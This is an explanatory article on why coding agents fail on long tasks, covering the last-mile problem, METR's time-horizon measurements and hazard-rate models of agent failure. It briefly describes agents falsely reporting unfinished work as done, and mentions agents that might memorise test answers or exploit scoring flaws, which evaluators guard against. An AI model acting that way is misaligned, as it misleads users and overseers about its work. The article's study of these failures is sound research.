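# Why language-model agents fail on long coding tasks, and the last-mile problem in autonomous coding

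## What do "long-horizon degradation" and "the last mile" mean?

A coding agent is a language model that writes software by repeatedly calling a tool, such as a terminal or a text editor, reading the result, and choosing the next call. Programmers now give these agents jobs that would take a person days or weeks. Agents succeed less often on longer jobs, which researchers often call "long-horizon degradation", where the horizon is the length of the task. In many of the failures, most of the program works and the agent reports that it has finished, but something the user needs is missing or broken. Practitioners call the work needed to turn mostly working software into finished, accepted software "the last mile". Both phrases cover several different things, and an explanation that fits one of these things may not apply to another.

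### A coding agent at work

In this invented example, a user asks an agent to rebuild *tally*, a small command-line tool (a program run by typing commands). Its eight commands read tables from text files and sort, filter, join and sum them. The agent gets the finished program and its manual but no source code. It can run tally on any input and see the output, and it has to write new code that behaves the same way. Each of the 200 tests runs the new program on one input and compares its output with the original's.

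A run is one attempt at the job, from the first instruction to the end. It consists of steps, each of which is one call to the model together with the tool action that follows. For example, the model might produce a command that runs tally on a file with an empty row. The harness, which is the program surrounding the model, executes the command and adds the output to the record of the run. The harness also runs the loop, supplies the tools, enforces any limits on steps, time or money, and controls when the run ends. When the model produces a message saying that the work is complete, a simple harness stops, while a stricter one runs some checks first and may send the agent back to work.

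Between steps the model retains nothing except the text that the harness sends it again. That text has to fit into the context window, the amount the model can take into account at once, which engineers count in tokens (short pieces of text, often a word or part of one). Suppose the window holds 200,000 tokens and each step adds 2,000. After 100 steps it is full. A common way to continue is compaction: the harness replaces the older part of the record with a summary, here perhaps 10,000 tokens long. On these numbers a run of 400 steps goes through four compactions. If the agent discovered at step 30 that tally counts an empty cell as zero in a sum but skips it in an average, it still has that fact at step 300 only if the fact got into every summary, or into a file that the agent opens again. (It could also rediscover it by running tally, at the cost of more steps.)

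The agent never sees the 200 tests. If it did, it could write a program that stores 200 answers and does nothing else. Two benchmarks from 2026 work much like the tally example. *ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026) lets agents run a program but not open its file, cuts off their internet access and reveals none of the tests. The research organisation Epoch AI built *MirrorCode* with METR, a group that measures how well AI agents handle long tasks. *MirrorCode* also asks for whole programs, and it withholds some of its tests so that agents can't just store the answers. Graders can report a partial score, which is the share of tests the new program passes, or full completion, which for tally means passing all 200.

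### Four meanings of "long"

Rebuilding tally is a long task, but the word could refer to any of four quantities. The figures for tally are invented.

| Measure | What it counts | Tally |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Human working time | Hours a skilled person would need without AI | 80 hours |
| Dependent steps | The longest chain in which each step needs the one before | about 30 |
| Tokens | Text that the run produces and reads | 800,000 in the full record |
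| Clock time | Hours from start to finish of the agent's run | 3 hours |

Researchers usually compare tasks of different kinds by how long they would take a human. An agent's time horizon is the task length, in human working time, at which a statistical fit predicts that the agent will succeed at a stated rate, usually 50% or 80%. The time an agent spends on a task can be very different. Epoch AI estimates that an engineer would need 2 to 17 weeks to rebuild gotree, a bioinformatics toolkit in its benchmark, which is a range of more than a factor of eight. Claude Opus 4.7 spent 14 hours on it.

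Dependence between steps is harder to see from outside. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of research on long-running agents, defines a task's horizon as the number of sequential decisions it requires, and treats this as a property of the task rather than of the system attempting it. All eight tally commands need the code that reads files, but sorting does not depend on summing, so a mistake in the sum does not affect the sort. A run of 400 steps may therefore contain no chain of dependent steps longer than 30. Finding one obscure bug may take a person only an afternoon, but each step can depend on the one before it, so that one mistake undermines every later step.

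The number of steps an agent takes also doesn't show how many the task needs. On the same 200 ProgramBench tasks, GPT 5.4 averaged 16 model calls and Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 475. One call can write a single line or an entire file, and an agent that makes few calls may be efficient or may have left part of the work undone.

The number of tokens doesn't reliably track the number of steps either. An agent that prints a large data file to its terminal can fill most of its context window in one step. Conversely, Chen and colleagues note that a harness that summarises aggressively can carry a task with very many steps through a short context, at some risk to correctness. Token counts are also ambiguous. Tally's full record comes to 800,000 tokens, but the model rereads its current window at every step, so it processes about 40 million tokens over the whole run. A token budget therefore needs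 to specify which of these totals it limits.

Clock time depends on the speed of the model and the machines, and on waiting. If 50 of the 400 steps each wait ten minutes for a slow build, the tally run takes more than eleven hours instead of three, while the other measures stay the same. One MirrorCode run lasted 19 days without human intervention. ProgramBench limits each run to 1,000 steps and six hours, so a slow model can run out of time with most of its steps unused.

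The distinction matters because each proposed explanation of failure concerns a particular kind of length. Failures from compounding errors should depend on the number of steps in the chain, and failures from a crowded context window should depend on the number of tokens. Human working time is a convenient measure of task length, but it usually rises with both, so it doesn't reliably show which one is causing failures.

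### Four things that go wrong

Two kinds of failure also need separating. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026), a synthesis of 27 papers on the limitations of agents, groups two kinds of finding under "long-horizon degradation from context accumulation". Some papers report that agents fail more often on tasks that take people longer. Others report that as a conversation grows, agents re-read files they have already processed and repeat tool calls that have already failed. The category's name attributes both findings to context accumulation. That is plausible for the re-reading, but it is a hypothesis for the failures on longer tasks, since those tasks may also be harder for reasons unrelated to context.

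*Lower success on longer tasks* is a comparison between tasks. Suppose the user asks for fifty tools, some much smaller than tally and some much larger, and the agent completes most of the small ones but few of the large ones. We can't infer from this how any single run went. Perhaps the agent cannot decode a certain binary file format, whether at step 5 or step 500, and large tools depend on that format more often. In that case, its steps are as good at the end of a run as at the start. It works until the budget is gone, and the large tools it delivers are far from finished.

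*Within-run decline* is a fall in the quality of the agent's steps between the early and late parts of a run. For example, at step 40 the agent reads a page of tally's manual once and writes correct code from it, but at step 350 it opens the same page three times and reruns a command that failed a minute earlier. It may still recover and pass all 200 tests, having wasted some money, and it may do so as reliably on large tools as on small ones. Harder work late in a run can look like decline. An agent that builds the easy commands first will make more mistakes later even if its ability never changes, so a convincing test has to pose equally hard problems early and late in a run.

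An *early stop* is the agent's decision to end a run while both work and budget remain. Chen and colleagues list this among the typical failures of agents on long tasks, as "declaring a half-finished job done". In the tally case, the agent writes four of the eight commands competently, then reports success at step 150 of the 1,000 it is allowed. If the harness cuts the run off at a limit, that is not an early stop, even if the program is in the same state. Early stops can also happen on short tasks. An agent could stop after twenty good steps on a tool that would take a person one morning, with half the tests failing. It might stop early no more often on bigger tools.

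An agent's work can also be *nearly finished but not acceptable*. The rebuilt tally passes 197 tests and fails three, all on cells that contain a comma inside quotation marks. The agent worked steadily to the end of its budget, and it leaves such gaps in small tools as often as in large ones. Whether the gap matters depends on who has to accept the result. A user whose files never contain such cells won't notice it, but the tool is useless to someone with a table of postal addresses. In a real case described by Epoch AI, the best rebuilds of gotree passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests and failed on one rarely used command for editing dates. Epoch AI calls them near-perfect but says they do not strictly solve the task. Even passing every test would not guarantee acceptance, since tally could match the original on all 200 inputs but take ten minutes to process a file that the original handles in two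 seconds.

In practice these failures do occur together, and one can cause another. For example, if a compaction drops the list of commands still to write, the agent may stop early. The final score does not show which of them occurred. A tally rebuild that passes 140 of 200 tests could come from an agent that stopped with time to spare, one whose work gradually got worse, or one that tried everything and could not do the rest. Someone has to read the record of the run to tell these apart.

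### From telephone wires to the "70% problem"

The phrase "last mile" comes from telecommunications, where it means the link between a customer's premises and the rest of the network. The National Research Council's *Broadband* (2002), a report on American home internet access, notes that this link can also be called the "first mile", depending on one's perspective, and that some had come to regard it as a critical bottleneck. Much of the difficulty is that the wire to a home serves only one household, so its cost can't be spread across thousands of customers as a trunk line's can. Logistics took over the phrase for the stretch between the last distribution centre and the recipient. *Framework of Last Mile Logistics Research* (2019), a review of 155 papers, found none older than 2001, and it cites estimates that this stretch accounts for 13% to 75% of total supply chain cost.

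Software developers had the idea long before they borrowed the name. In September 1985, Jon Bentley's *Bumper-Sticker Computer Science*, a magazine column of advice from readers, included a rule from Tom Cargill of Bell Labs. Under this rule, the first 90 percent of the code takes the first 90 percent of the schedule, and the last 10 percent takes "the other 90 percent". The total of 180 percent is a joke about projects that overrun. Bentley called it the "Rule of Credibility", but programmers now call it the ninety-ninety rule. It isn't based on measurement, and Bentley advised readers to take every saying in the column with a grain of salt. Still, it shows that programmers complained about the end of a project decades before any AI wrote code, so a hard last tenth is not by itself evidence of a weakness specific to agents.

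The AI version dates from December 2024, when Addy Osmani's *The 70% problem* described what happened when non-engineers built software with AI tools. They got 70% of the way surprisingly quickly and then got stuck. A small fix would break something else, and repairing that would create two more problems. (Programmers call it a regression when a change breaks something that used to work.) The 70% figure came from a post on X by Peter Yang, writing from personal experience as a non-engineer. A shorter definition by Osmani, also titled *The 70% Problem*, says the remaining 30% tends to include unusual inputs, security holes and connections to other systems, and that it takes longer than the first 70%, which is close to Cargill's rule with different percentages.

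Most of the tools in that first account made each change only when a person asked for it. By January 2026, agents were doing far more of the work unattended. In *The 80% Problem in Agentic Coding*, Osmani revised the figure to 80% or higher for certain kinds of projects, mainly new ones, and called the remainder the "last mile". Osmani thought the problem itself had changed more than the number. Earlier tools made syntax errors, but agents now misunderstood something early on and built a whole feature on the mistake.

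None of these percentages is a measurement, and they refer to different things. Cargill's rule is about the amount of code, Yang's post is about distance to a goal, and Osmani's *Beyond Vibe Coding* (2025) is about requirements, roughly 70% of them. A benchmark's partial score is the share of tests passed. Suppose the rebuilt tally passes 190 of its 200 tests, and the ten failures all involve dates. Its 95% score doesn't measure how much work is left. If the agent has left out one line, the job is practically done. If it chose at the start to store dates in a form that cannot represent time zones, and all eight commands rely on that form, a large part of the work remains.

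## How fast does success fall as tasks take people longer?

On METR's figures, a 2025 agent that finished half of all two-hour tasks would have finished just over a third of four-hour tasks and about a seventh of sixteen-hour tasks. Task length here is the time a skilled person would take without AI. Success falls gradually as tasks get longer. It is less clear how well these figures apply to ordinary work, because OpenAI and Google have reported much shorter time horizons for agents on tasks from the companies' own researchers.

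### From timed people to a time horizon

METR's method starts with how long tasks take people. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), the study that introduced the method, used 170 tasks. Sixty-six are tasks that take a person seconds, such as choosing which of four files is a shell script. Another 97, from a collection called HCAST, take between a minute and about 30 hours. One nine-minute task is to fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation. Another, which takes just under an hour, is to write a script that converts data from one format to another, after working out the rules from examples. The remaining seven tasks are machine-learning research problems that take eight hours each.

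Contractors with about five years' experience on average make timed attempts at the tasks, generally with the same instructions and tools as the agents. They earn $50 to $100 an hour plus bonuses, including one for the fastest time on a task, according to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026). METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person needs an hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long.

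Only successful attempts count towards a task's length, which makes tasks look shorter than they are because it leaves out people who struggled. In the original study, people succeeded in only 286 of 558 attempts at the HCAST and machine-learning research tasks. But tasks can also look longer than they are, because the contractors have never seen the code before, whereas most professionals work on projects they know. When Kwa and colleagues timed fixes to METR's own software, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. METR therefore suggests reading a two-hour task as one that would take a new hire or a freelancer two hours.

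In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, each agent attempts every task six times independently, within a limit on tokens and time. A program scores the results. Reviewers then check suspicious runs to see whether the agent exploited a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task, and rescore them if necessary.

Finally METR fits a logistic curve to each agent's results, which gives a predicted chance of success for any human time. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, writes the curve as

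$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

where $t$ is the human time, $h$ is the 50% horizon and $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls. When $t = h$ the chance is one half, whatever the value of $\beta$. For the chance to be 80%, $(t/h)^{\beta}$ has to equal 1/4, so the 80% horizon is the 50% horizon divided by $4^{1/\beta}$. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were roughly five times shorter than 50% horizons, which puts $\beta$ at about 0.86. For an agent with a 50% horizon of two hours, the curve then gives these predictions:

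| Human time | Predicted success |
| --- | --- |
| 35 seconds | 99% |
| 9 minutes | 90% |
| 24 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 64% |
| 2 hours | 50% |
| 4 hours | 36% |
| 8 hours | 23% |
| 16 hours | 14% |

Each doubling of the human time multiplies the odds of success by about 0.55. This is a gentle slope, which is bad news for anyone who needs reliability. To get from 50% to 99%, a user would have to choose tasks about 200 times shorter. (METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because it would need many more very short tasks to measure them, so the first row relies heavily on the assumed shape of the curve.)

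A predicted success rate of 50% can average over tasks the agent always solves, tasks it never solves, and tasks it solves only sometimes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, METR found that a GPT-5 agent succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found a similar consistency in METR's data for 26 models. In 83% of cases, an agent's repeated runs at a task all had the same outcome. If each run were independent, with the probability of success given by the fitted curve, the figure would be about 60%.

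A calculation by Merlet Echavarría, which Zhao cites, shows a similar pattern. Requiring all four of four runs to succeed shortens the 50% horizon by a factor of about 2.4. If every task of the same length were equally hard for the agent, the curve above would give a factor of about seven. Much of the fall in success therefore comes from a growing share of tasks that the agent can't do at all, so running it again will often not help.

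METR compares success rates across different tasks and never observes the same task at two lengths. Zhao proves that curves this shallow are compatible with a risk of fatal error that falls, stays constant or rises during a task. The horizon data therefore can't show whether a constant hazard rate explains the decline.

### From 50 minutes to the end of the scale

In March 2025 the best model that Kwa and colleagues tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a 50% horizon of around 50 minutes, meaning that it would be expected to complete about half of the tasks that take people that long. The horizon of the leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Kwa and colleagues also scored the longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as whether the environment changes while the agent works. Among tasks of equal length, agents did worse on the messier ones, but they improved at a similar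 rate on messy and clean tasks.

These results are now out of date. By the end of 2025 the leading models could do most of the tasks, and in January 2026 METR expanded the set to 228. The new version, *Time Horizon 1.1*, has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, up from 14. METR also changed the software it uses to run the tests. The estimated doubling time from 2019 onwards stayed at 196 days, but the estimate since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, and the estimate since 2024 fell from 109 to 89.

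Part of this acceleration came from the choice of tasks. With the new task set, the estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6 and the estimate for GPT-5 rose from 138 minutes to 214, which made the trend line steeper. METR thinks the added tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, but regards the new set as an improvement overall.

The table gives METR's estimates for six models, with 95% intervals that METR obtains by repeatedly resampling the tasks and runs. The 80% horizons come from *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a post relaying METR's figures for the original task set.

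| Model | 50% horizon, 1.1 tasks | 95% interval | 50% horizon, original tasks | 80% horizon, original tasks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 h | 5.3 h to 66 h | – | – |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 h 20 min | 2 h 50 min to 12 h 9 min | 4 h 49 min | – |
| GPT-5 | 3 h 34 min | 1 h 57 min to 8 h | 2 h 18 min | 25 min |
| o3 | 2 h 1 min | 1 h 14 min to 3 h 21 min | 1 h 34 min | 20 min |
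| Claude Opus 4 | 1 h 41 min | 58 min to 2 h 50 min | 1 h 26 min | 20 min |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 h | 32 min to 1 h 46 min | 56 min | – |

The figures for Claude Opus 4.6 are from Cotra (2026), *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. Cotra, who works at METR, predicted in January that the longest horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of 2026, but in March called that forecast much too conservative. METR's first estimate for the model, in February, was 14 hours 30 minutes at 50% success and only 1 hour 3 minutes at 80%. The ratio between the two is about 14, compared with about five for the 2025 models, which implies that success falls much more gradually as tasks get longer. This ratio should be treated with caution because METR corrected a mistake in its fitting procedure on 3 March.

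Cotra did not take the 12 hours literally either. To find the task length at which success falls to 50%, the fit needs tasks on both sides of that length, including enough long ones that the agent fails. The longest tasks in the set take people about 30 hours, but the interval for Claude Opus 4.6 extends to 66 hours. The human times for long tasks are also uncertain, because METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the rest. If an agent solves nearly every task, a few tasks with estimated lengths determine whether its measured horizon is 15 hours or 50. In May 2026, when METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the current tasks.

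METR published its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), in November 2026. The full title also includes the words "are getting harder to measure". The update includes more open-ended tasks and tasks that should take people far longer than those in the original set, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report in *MIT Technology Review*. Some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but models remained weaker at tasks that need judgment than at coding. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

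One likely reason is how developers train the models. Reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems and gets a reward for success, works well when a program can check the answer, as it can for much of coding and mathematics. It is harder to apply to choosing a research direction, because nobody may know for months whether the choice was good. An agent can therefore complete a long coding task but fail at a much shorter one that depends on judgment, and the time a task takes people doesn't capture this difference.

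### How solid are the estimates?

METR's curve assumes that a task's difficulty for an AI rises linearly with the logarithm of the time it takes a person. Nguyen and Fithian dropped that assumption. They used item-response theory, a statistical method used in many standardised exams, which estimates each question's difficulty and each candidate's ability from the pattern of right and wrong answers. They then related each task's difficulty to its human time with a spline, a flexible curve that can bend to fit the data.

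The spline is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to straight elsewhere. This means that a typical 30-minute task in METR's collection is hardly more difficult for an AI than a typical two-minute one. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same size on METR's chart.

Nguyen and Fithian tested the new curves on tasks held back from the fitting, and the curves' point estimates beat a version of METR's method on all twelve measures. The gains were largest for GPT-4-era models, whose horizons were 2 to 15 minutes. For the strongest models, the two methods' curves nearly coincide, so the 50% horizons in the table above would not change much. But the 80% horizons for the 2025 models, at 20 to 25 minutes, fall inside the flat stretch, where a small change in success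 rate moves the horizon a long way, so a five-minute difference between them means little.

Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that the horizon has grown exponentially, but they warn that difficulty won't necessarily keep rising in a straight line if METR adds longer tasks. The rise might flatten again after 30 hours, or get steeper.

The human times are a separate source of error. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a LessWrong post, ErnestScribbler (2026) carried the uncertainty in each task's human time through the whole calculation instead of treating the time as exact. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons were less stable. Accounting for failed human attempts raised them by 28% to 47%, which makes sense because someone who gives up after three hours would have needed more than three. A systematic error in the human times as large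 as the typical difference between people would shift every horizon by a factor of 2.3, up or down.

The doubling time holds up much better because only an error that differs between short and long tasks can change it. If METR's contractors were all twice as slow as METR believes, every task would really be half as long and every model's horizon would halve, but the doubling time would stay the same. ErnestScribbler suggests that METR may have introduced an error that does differ by giving the harder tasks to stronger people, and METR's public data can't rule this out.

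The 80% horizons are even less robust. Zhao describes a reanalysis by Jonas Moss that allows tasks of the same length to differ in difficulty. In it, the 80% horizon differs by about a factor of ten depending on whether it is calculated for a task of typical difficulty for its length or for one drawn at random. The random draw is more relevant to a user who doesn't know in advance which tasks will be unusually hard.

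### Agents on their developers' own work

METR's tasks are self-contained, have clear instructions and come with a program that checks the answer. Few jobs are like that. In 2026 OpenAI and Google began publishing measurements of how their agents did on real internal research.

In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and judged which results to pursue.

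OpenAI's November follow-up, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), covered where performance remained uneven. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that OpenAI's agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help. This is compatible with the September announcement, because an intern working under direction can ask for help, and the 46% includes only tasks completed without it. But on more than half of the tasks, a person had to step in or the work failed.

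The agents' success at OpenAI varied greatly with the kind of work. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs (the long computations that produce a new model) but only 25% of complex coding tasks on inference, the software that runs a finished model. On the curve from the start of this section, success falls that far only when a task takes people about 17 times longer. Some of the difference at OpenAI may be due to length, if the inference tasks were bigger, but hours alone aren't enough to predict an agent's chances.

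In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the writer Ramez Naam used the OpenAI data and figures from the model card released with Google's Gemini 4 Argon to argue that forecasters had been badly misled. Naam converted scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, into the METR horizons they would imply. At 80% success, the horizons implied for the companies' models were 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's. For the best model available on 1 September, the implied 80% horizon was 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's internal horizon of about 12 minutes and 177 times Google's of about 9 minutes.

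Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon had grown far more slowly between June and October than the METR trend predicts. Naam argues that benchmarks miss the messiness of real work because they favor well-defined tasks that a machine can grade.

The larger ratios are weaker evidence. The 26.7-hour figure is a conversion from another index, and METR had stopped trusting its own direct measurements at 16 hours, even at the 50% level. The comparison also sets the best model from any company against the internal results of OpenAI and Google, so Anthropic might simply be far ahead of both, an objection Naam answers in an addendum. The ratios that need explaining are 33 and 41, which avoid this problem by comparing like with like.

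Much of the gap could come from whose working time each side measures. METR measures how long tasks take people new to the code, who took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers on METR's own software. If OpenAI's 12 minutes is how long a researcher who knows the project would take, the same work might take a contractor between one hour and three and a half. The two sides may also define success differently. METR's programs check whether the output meets a fixed test, whereas a researcher wants something usable, and METR has found that agents score substantially lower when people judge the work as a whole. METR also expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks, so a 33-fold gap between two kinds of work is consistent with its measurements. The gap does mean that a horizon on METR's tasks isn't the length of job an agent can do in general.

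Another objection in Naam's addendum concerns impossible tasks. Kwa and colleagues made sure that a person had completed every task in the original set at least once, but researchers sometimes ask for things that nobody could do, perhaps because the idea is wrong or the data do not exist. Impossible tasks lower the 80% horizon much more than the 50% horizon. Suppose that 19% of requests to the agent with the two-hour horizon are impossible (the number is invented). Even on the shortest tasks, it can succeed at most 81% of the time. Its 80% horizon drops from 24 minutes to about 45 seconds, while its 50% horizon drops from 120 minutes to 69. If 21% of requests were impossible, it would have no 80% horizon, because it could succeed at most 79% of the time.

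A modest share of impossible requests could produce nearly all of Naam's ratio, even if the agent is no worse than its benchmark results suggest. Whether it does depends on how many such requests there are at OpenAI and Google. A comparison of 50% horizons would be much less sensitive to them. If the 46% success rate and the 12-minute 80% horizon lie on one logistic curve, OpenAI's internal 50% horizon is a little over two hours, or about eleven times as long as the 80% horizon. That curve is flatter than is typical of the 2025 models. Impossible requests would flatten it, but so would a mixture of easy and very hard work, such as training-run checks and inference code.

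Naam's point about growth is harder to answer. A constant share of impossible requests lowers the 80% horizon by a constant factor, as does counting an insider's hours instead of a contractor's, but neither would slow its growth. METR's doubling times of 89 to 131 days imply that a horizon should roughly double, or a little more, between June and October. If OpenAI's internal horizon grew much less than that, either agents were improving more slowly on real research than on benchmarks, or the requests were changing. The September report describes researchers giving their agents increasingly complex tasks, which lends some support to the second explanation. If a two-hour request in October was harder than a two-hour request in June, the internal horizon would understate how much the agents had improved. Four months is also a short period for judging a trend, because METR's estimate for a single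 model can easily be off by a factor of two.

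## Can small errors multiplied over many steps explain the fall?

Small errors multiplied over many steps explain only part of the fall. If an agent runs the same small risk of a fatal mistake at every step, it will fail more often on tasks with more steps, even if the quality of its work never changes. This model roughly reproduces the shape of METR's results, but it predicts longer 80% horizons than METR has found. It also predicts that repeated runs at the same task will often end differently, whereas they usually end the same way. In experiments that gradually lengthen simple tasks, success sometimes falls much faster than the model predicts.

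### Per-step reliability

Suppose that a task has $H$ necessary steps, meaning that the task fails if the agent gets any of them wrong. Suppose also that the agent gets each one right with the same probability $p$, its per-step reliability, and that what happens at one step has no effect on the others. The chance of getting two steps right is $p \times p$, and the chance of getting all of them right is

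$$P(\text{success}) = p^H$$

To find the number of steps at which success falls to 50%, set $p^H$ equal to 0.5 and take logarithms:

$$H_{50} = \frac{\ln 0.5}{\ln p}$$

$H_{50}$ is 69 steps when $p = 0.99$ and 693 steps when $p = 0.999$. An improvement of less than one percentage point makes the horizon ten times longer because it cuts the error rate from one in 100 to one in 1,000. When errors are rare, $H_{50}$ is close to 0.69 divided by the error rate, so halving the error rate doubles the horizon. Two models can therefore perform almost equally well on short questions but differ greatly on long tasks.

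The result is very sensitive to $H$, which is hard to observe. In the invented 400-step run that rebuilds tally, an agent with $p = 0.99$ succeeds 2% of the time if all 400 steps are necessary. If only 100 are necessary, because the rest are checks and rereadings of the manual, it succeeds 37% of the time. The necessary steps don't have to depend on one another. Tally's sort and sum commands, for example, both have to work for the program to pass every test.

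### A half-life for agents

METR measures tasks in human working time and doesn't count steps. Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, carried the same idea over to METR's data. Ord, a researcher at the University of Oxford, proposed that each agent has a constant hazard rate: the same chance of a fatal error in every minute's worth of human work. Success then falls like the number of atoms in a radioactive sample. If $h$ is the 50% horizon, the chance of completing a task of length $t$ is

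$$S(t) = 0.5^{\,t/h}$$

and $h$ is the agent's half-life. This is $p^H$ with human minutes in place of steps. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose half-life was 59 minutes on METR's March 2025 figures, it works out at a reliability of 98.8% per human minute.

The formula gives the same answer whether we count an hour's work as one task or as six ten-minute tasks in a row. It also resolves a puzzle Ord raises about what a horizon means. If an agent can do a day's work, why can't it do two days' work by doing a day's work twice? On this account, an agent with a 50% chance of finishing each day's work has only a 25% chance of finishing both.

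Ord drew exponential curves over METR's results for six agents. These curves fitted about as well as METR's own, better for some agents and worse for others, with one adjustable number per agent instead of two. A constant hazard rate would also explain why METR found almost the same doubling time for 50% horizons (212 days) and 80% horizons (213 days), since halving the hazard rate doubles both horizons.

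Ord called the evidence "merely suggestive" and did not formally compare the fits. METR's human contractors did not follow the pattern. They succeeded on about half of the tasks that took an hour and a half. A constant hazard rate would then imply a success rate of about 6% at twelve hours, but theirs was still above 20%. People may be better at repairing their mistakes, or the decline may look slower because the figures pool people of different ability, and an average of several exponential curves falls more slowly than a single one.

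### Why the 80% horizon is too short

A constant hazard rate makes one prediction that doesn't depend on how good the agent is. The 80% horizon should always be the same fraction of the 50% horizon:

$$\frac{h_{80}}{h_{50}} = \frac{\ln 0.8}{\ln 0.5} \approx 0.32$$

The table compares this prediction with METR's estimates for six models on its original task set. The figures for Claude Opus 4.5 and the 80% horizon of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max come from a METR statement quoted in the LessWrong post *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50%-time horizon of around 4 hrs 49 mins*.

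| Model | 50% horizon | Predicted 80% horizon | METR's 80% horizon | Actual ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 min | 19 min | 15 min | 0.25 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 min | 28 min | 20 min | 0.23 |
| o3 | 94 min | 30 min | 20 min | 0.21 |
| GPT-5 | 138 min | 44 min | 25 min | 0.18 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 173 min | 56 min | 32 min | 0.18 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 min | 93 min | 27 min | 0.09 |

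Every model falls short of the prediction. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's shortfall is within the margin of error, as Ord pointed out, but Claude Opus 4.5 falls short by more than a factor of three.

Some of this may come from METR's method. In a note on the limits of time horizons, METR (2026) warns that the 50% and 80% horizons aren't independent, because both come from one curve with two parameters. If a model gets better at very long tasks, the whole curve flattens, and its 80% horizon can fall even though it does no worse on short tasks. According to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), most reasonable changes to the analysis lower the 50% horizons of recent models and often raise the 80% horizons, which would narrow the gap. The six models also attempted the same tasks, so the table is much weaker evidence than six separate tests would be. Still, METR's choice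 of curve can't easily explain a ratio of a fifth. If success fell exponentially, a logistic curve matched to it at the 50% point would give a ratio of 0.37, which is further from the measured values than the exponential's own ratio.

Hamilton (2026) refitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, a standard tool for studying how long patients or machine parts last. It adds one number, $k$, to Ord's formula:

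$$S(t) = 0.5^{\,(t/h)^k}$$

The hazard rate is constant when $k = 1$, falls as the task goes on when $k$ is below 1, and rises when $k$ is above 1. Hamilton found values below 1 for every model, mostly between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading ones, and 0.37 for the human contractors. When $k$ is 0.7, the 80% horizon is a fifth of the 50% horizon, about what Kwa and colleagues had found.

This changed Ord's mind, and in February 2026 he wrote in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that agents probably do not have a constant hazard rate. This means that agents do better than the half-life formula predicts on tasks longer than their 50% horizon and worse on shorter ones. For an agent with a two-hour horizon, the formula gives a success rate of 6% on eight-hour tasks and 0.4% on sixteen-hour ones, while the logistic curve in the previous section gives 23% and 14%.

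The Weibull curve isn't clearly the right one either. It fitted better than METR's logistic curve for seven models and worse for seven others. The two curves nearly coincide between 20% and 80% success but diverge at the extremes, and Ord notes that the Weibull's 99% horizon is a twentieth of the logistic's. Claude Opus 4.5's ratio of 0.09 would correspond to a $k$ of about 0.48, but in Hamilton's fit its $k$ was similar to that of other models, a mismatch that Ord suspects is due to noise.

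### Easy tasks and impossible ones

Differences between tasks can produce a falling hazard rate even if the risk on each task is constant throughout, as Ord noted in a 2025 footnote. So a falling rate alone doesn't show that agents settle into a task and make fewer mistakes as they go, which is roughly how Hamilton interprets it.

In an invented example, an agent's half-life is eight hours on half of all tasks and 30 minutes on the other half. Its average success rate is then 80% on 20-minute tasks and 50% on tasks of about 91 minutes, a ratio of 0.22 between the two lengths. The hazard rate seems to fall as tasks get longer only because nearly all the long tasks the agent completes are the kind with the eight-hour half-life.

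Suppose a new model has a half-life of 40 hours on the tasks that suit it and is no better on the rest. Its 50% horizon rises from 91 minutes to 140, but its 80% horizon rises only from 20 minutes to 22, so the ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon drops to 0.15. Similarly, Claude Opus 4.5 had a much longer 50% horizon than GPT-5.1-Codex-Max but a slightly shorter 80% horizon. A comment on the LessWrong post says that Claude Opus 4.5 completed about a quarter of the tasks that take people two to four hours, many of them in cybersecurity, but about half of those that take four to sixteen. A single hazard rate can't explain this result, because it would make success less likely on longer tasks.

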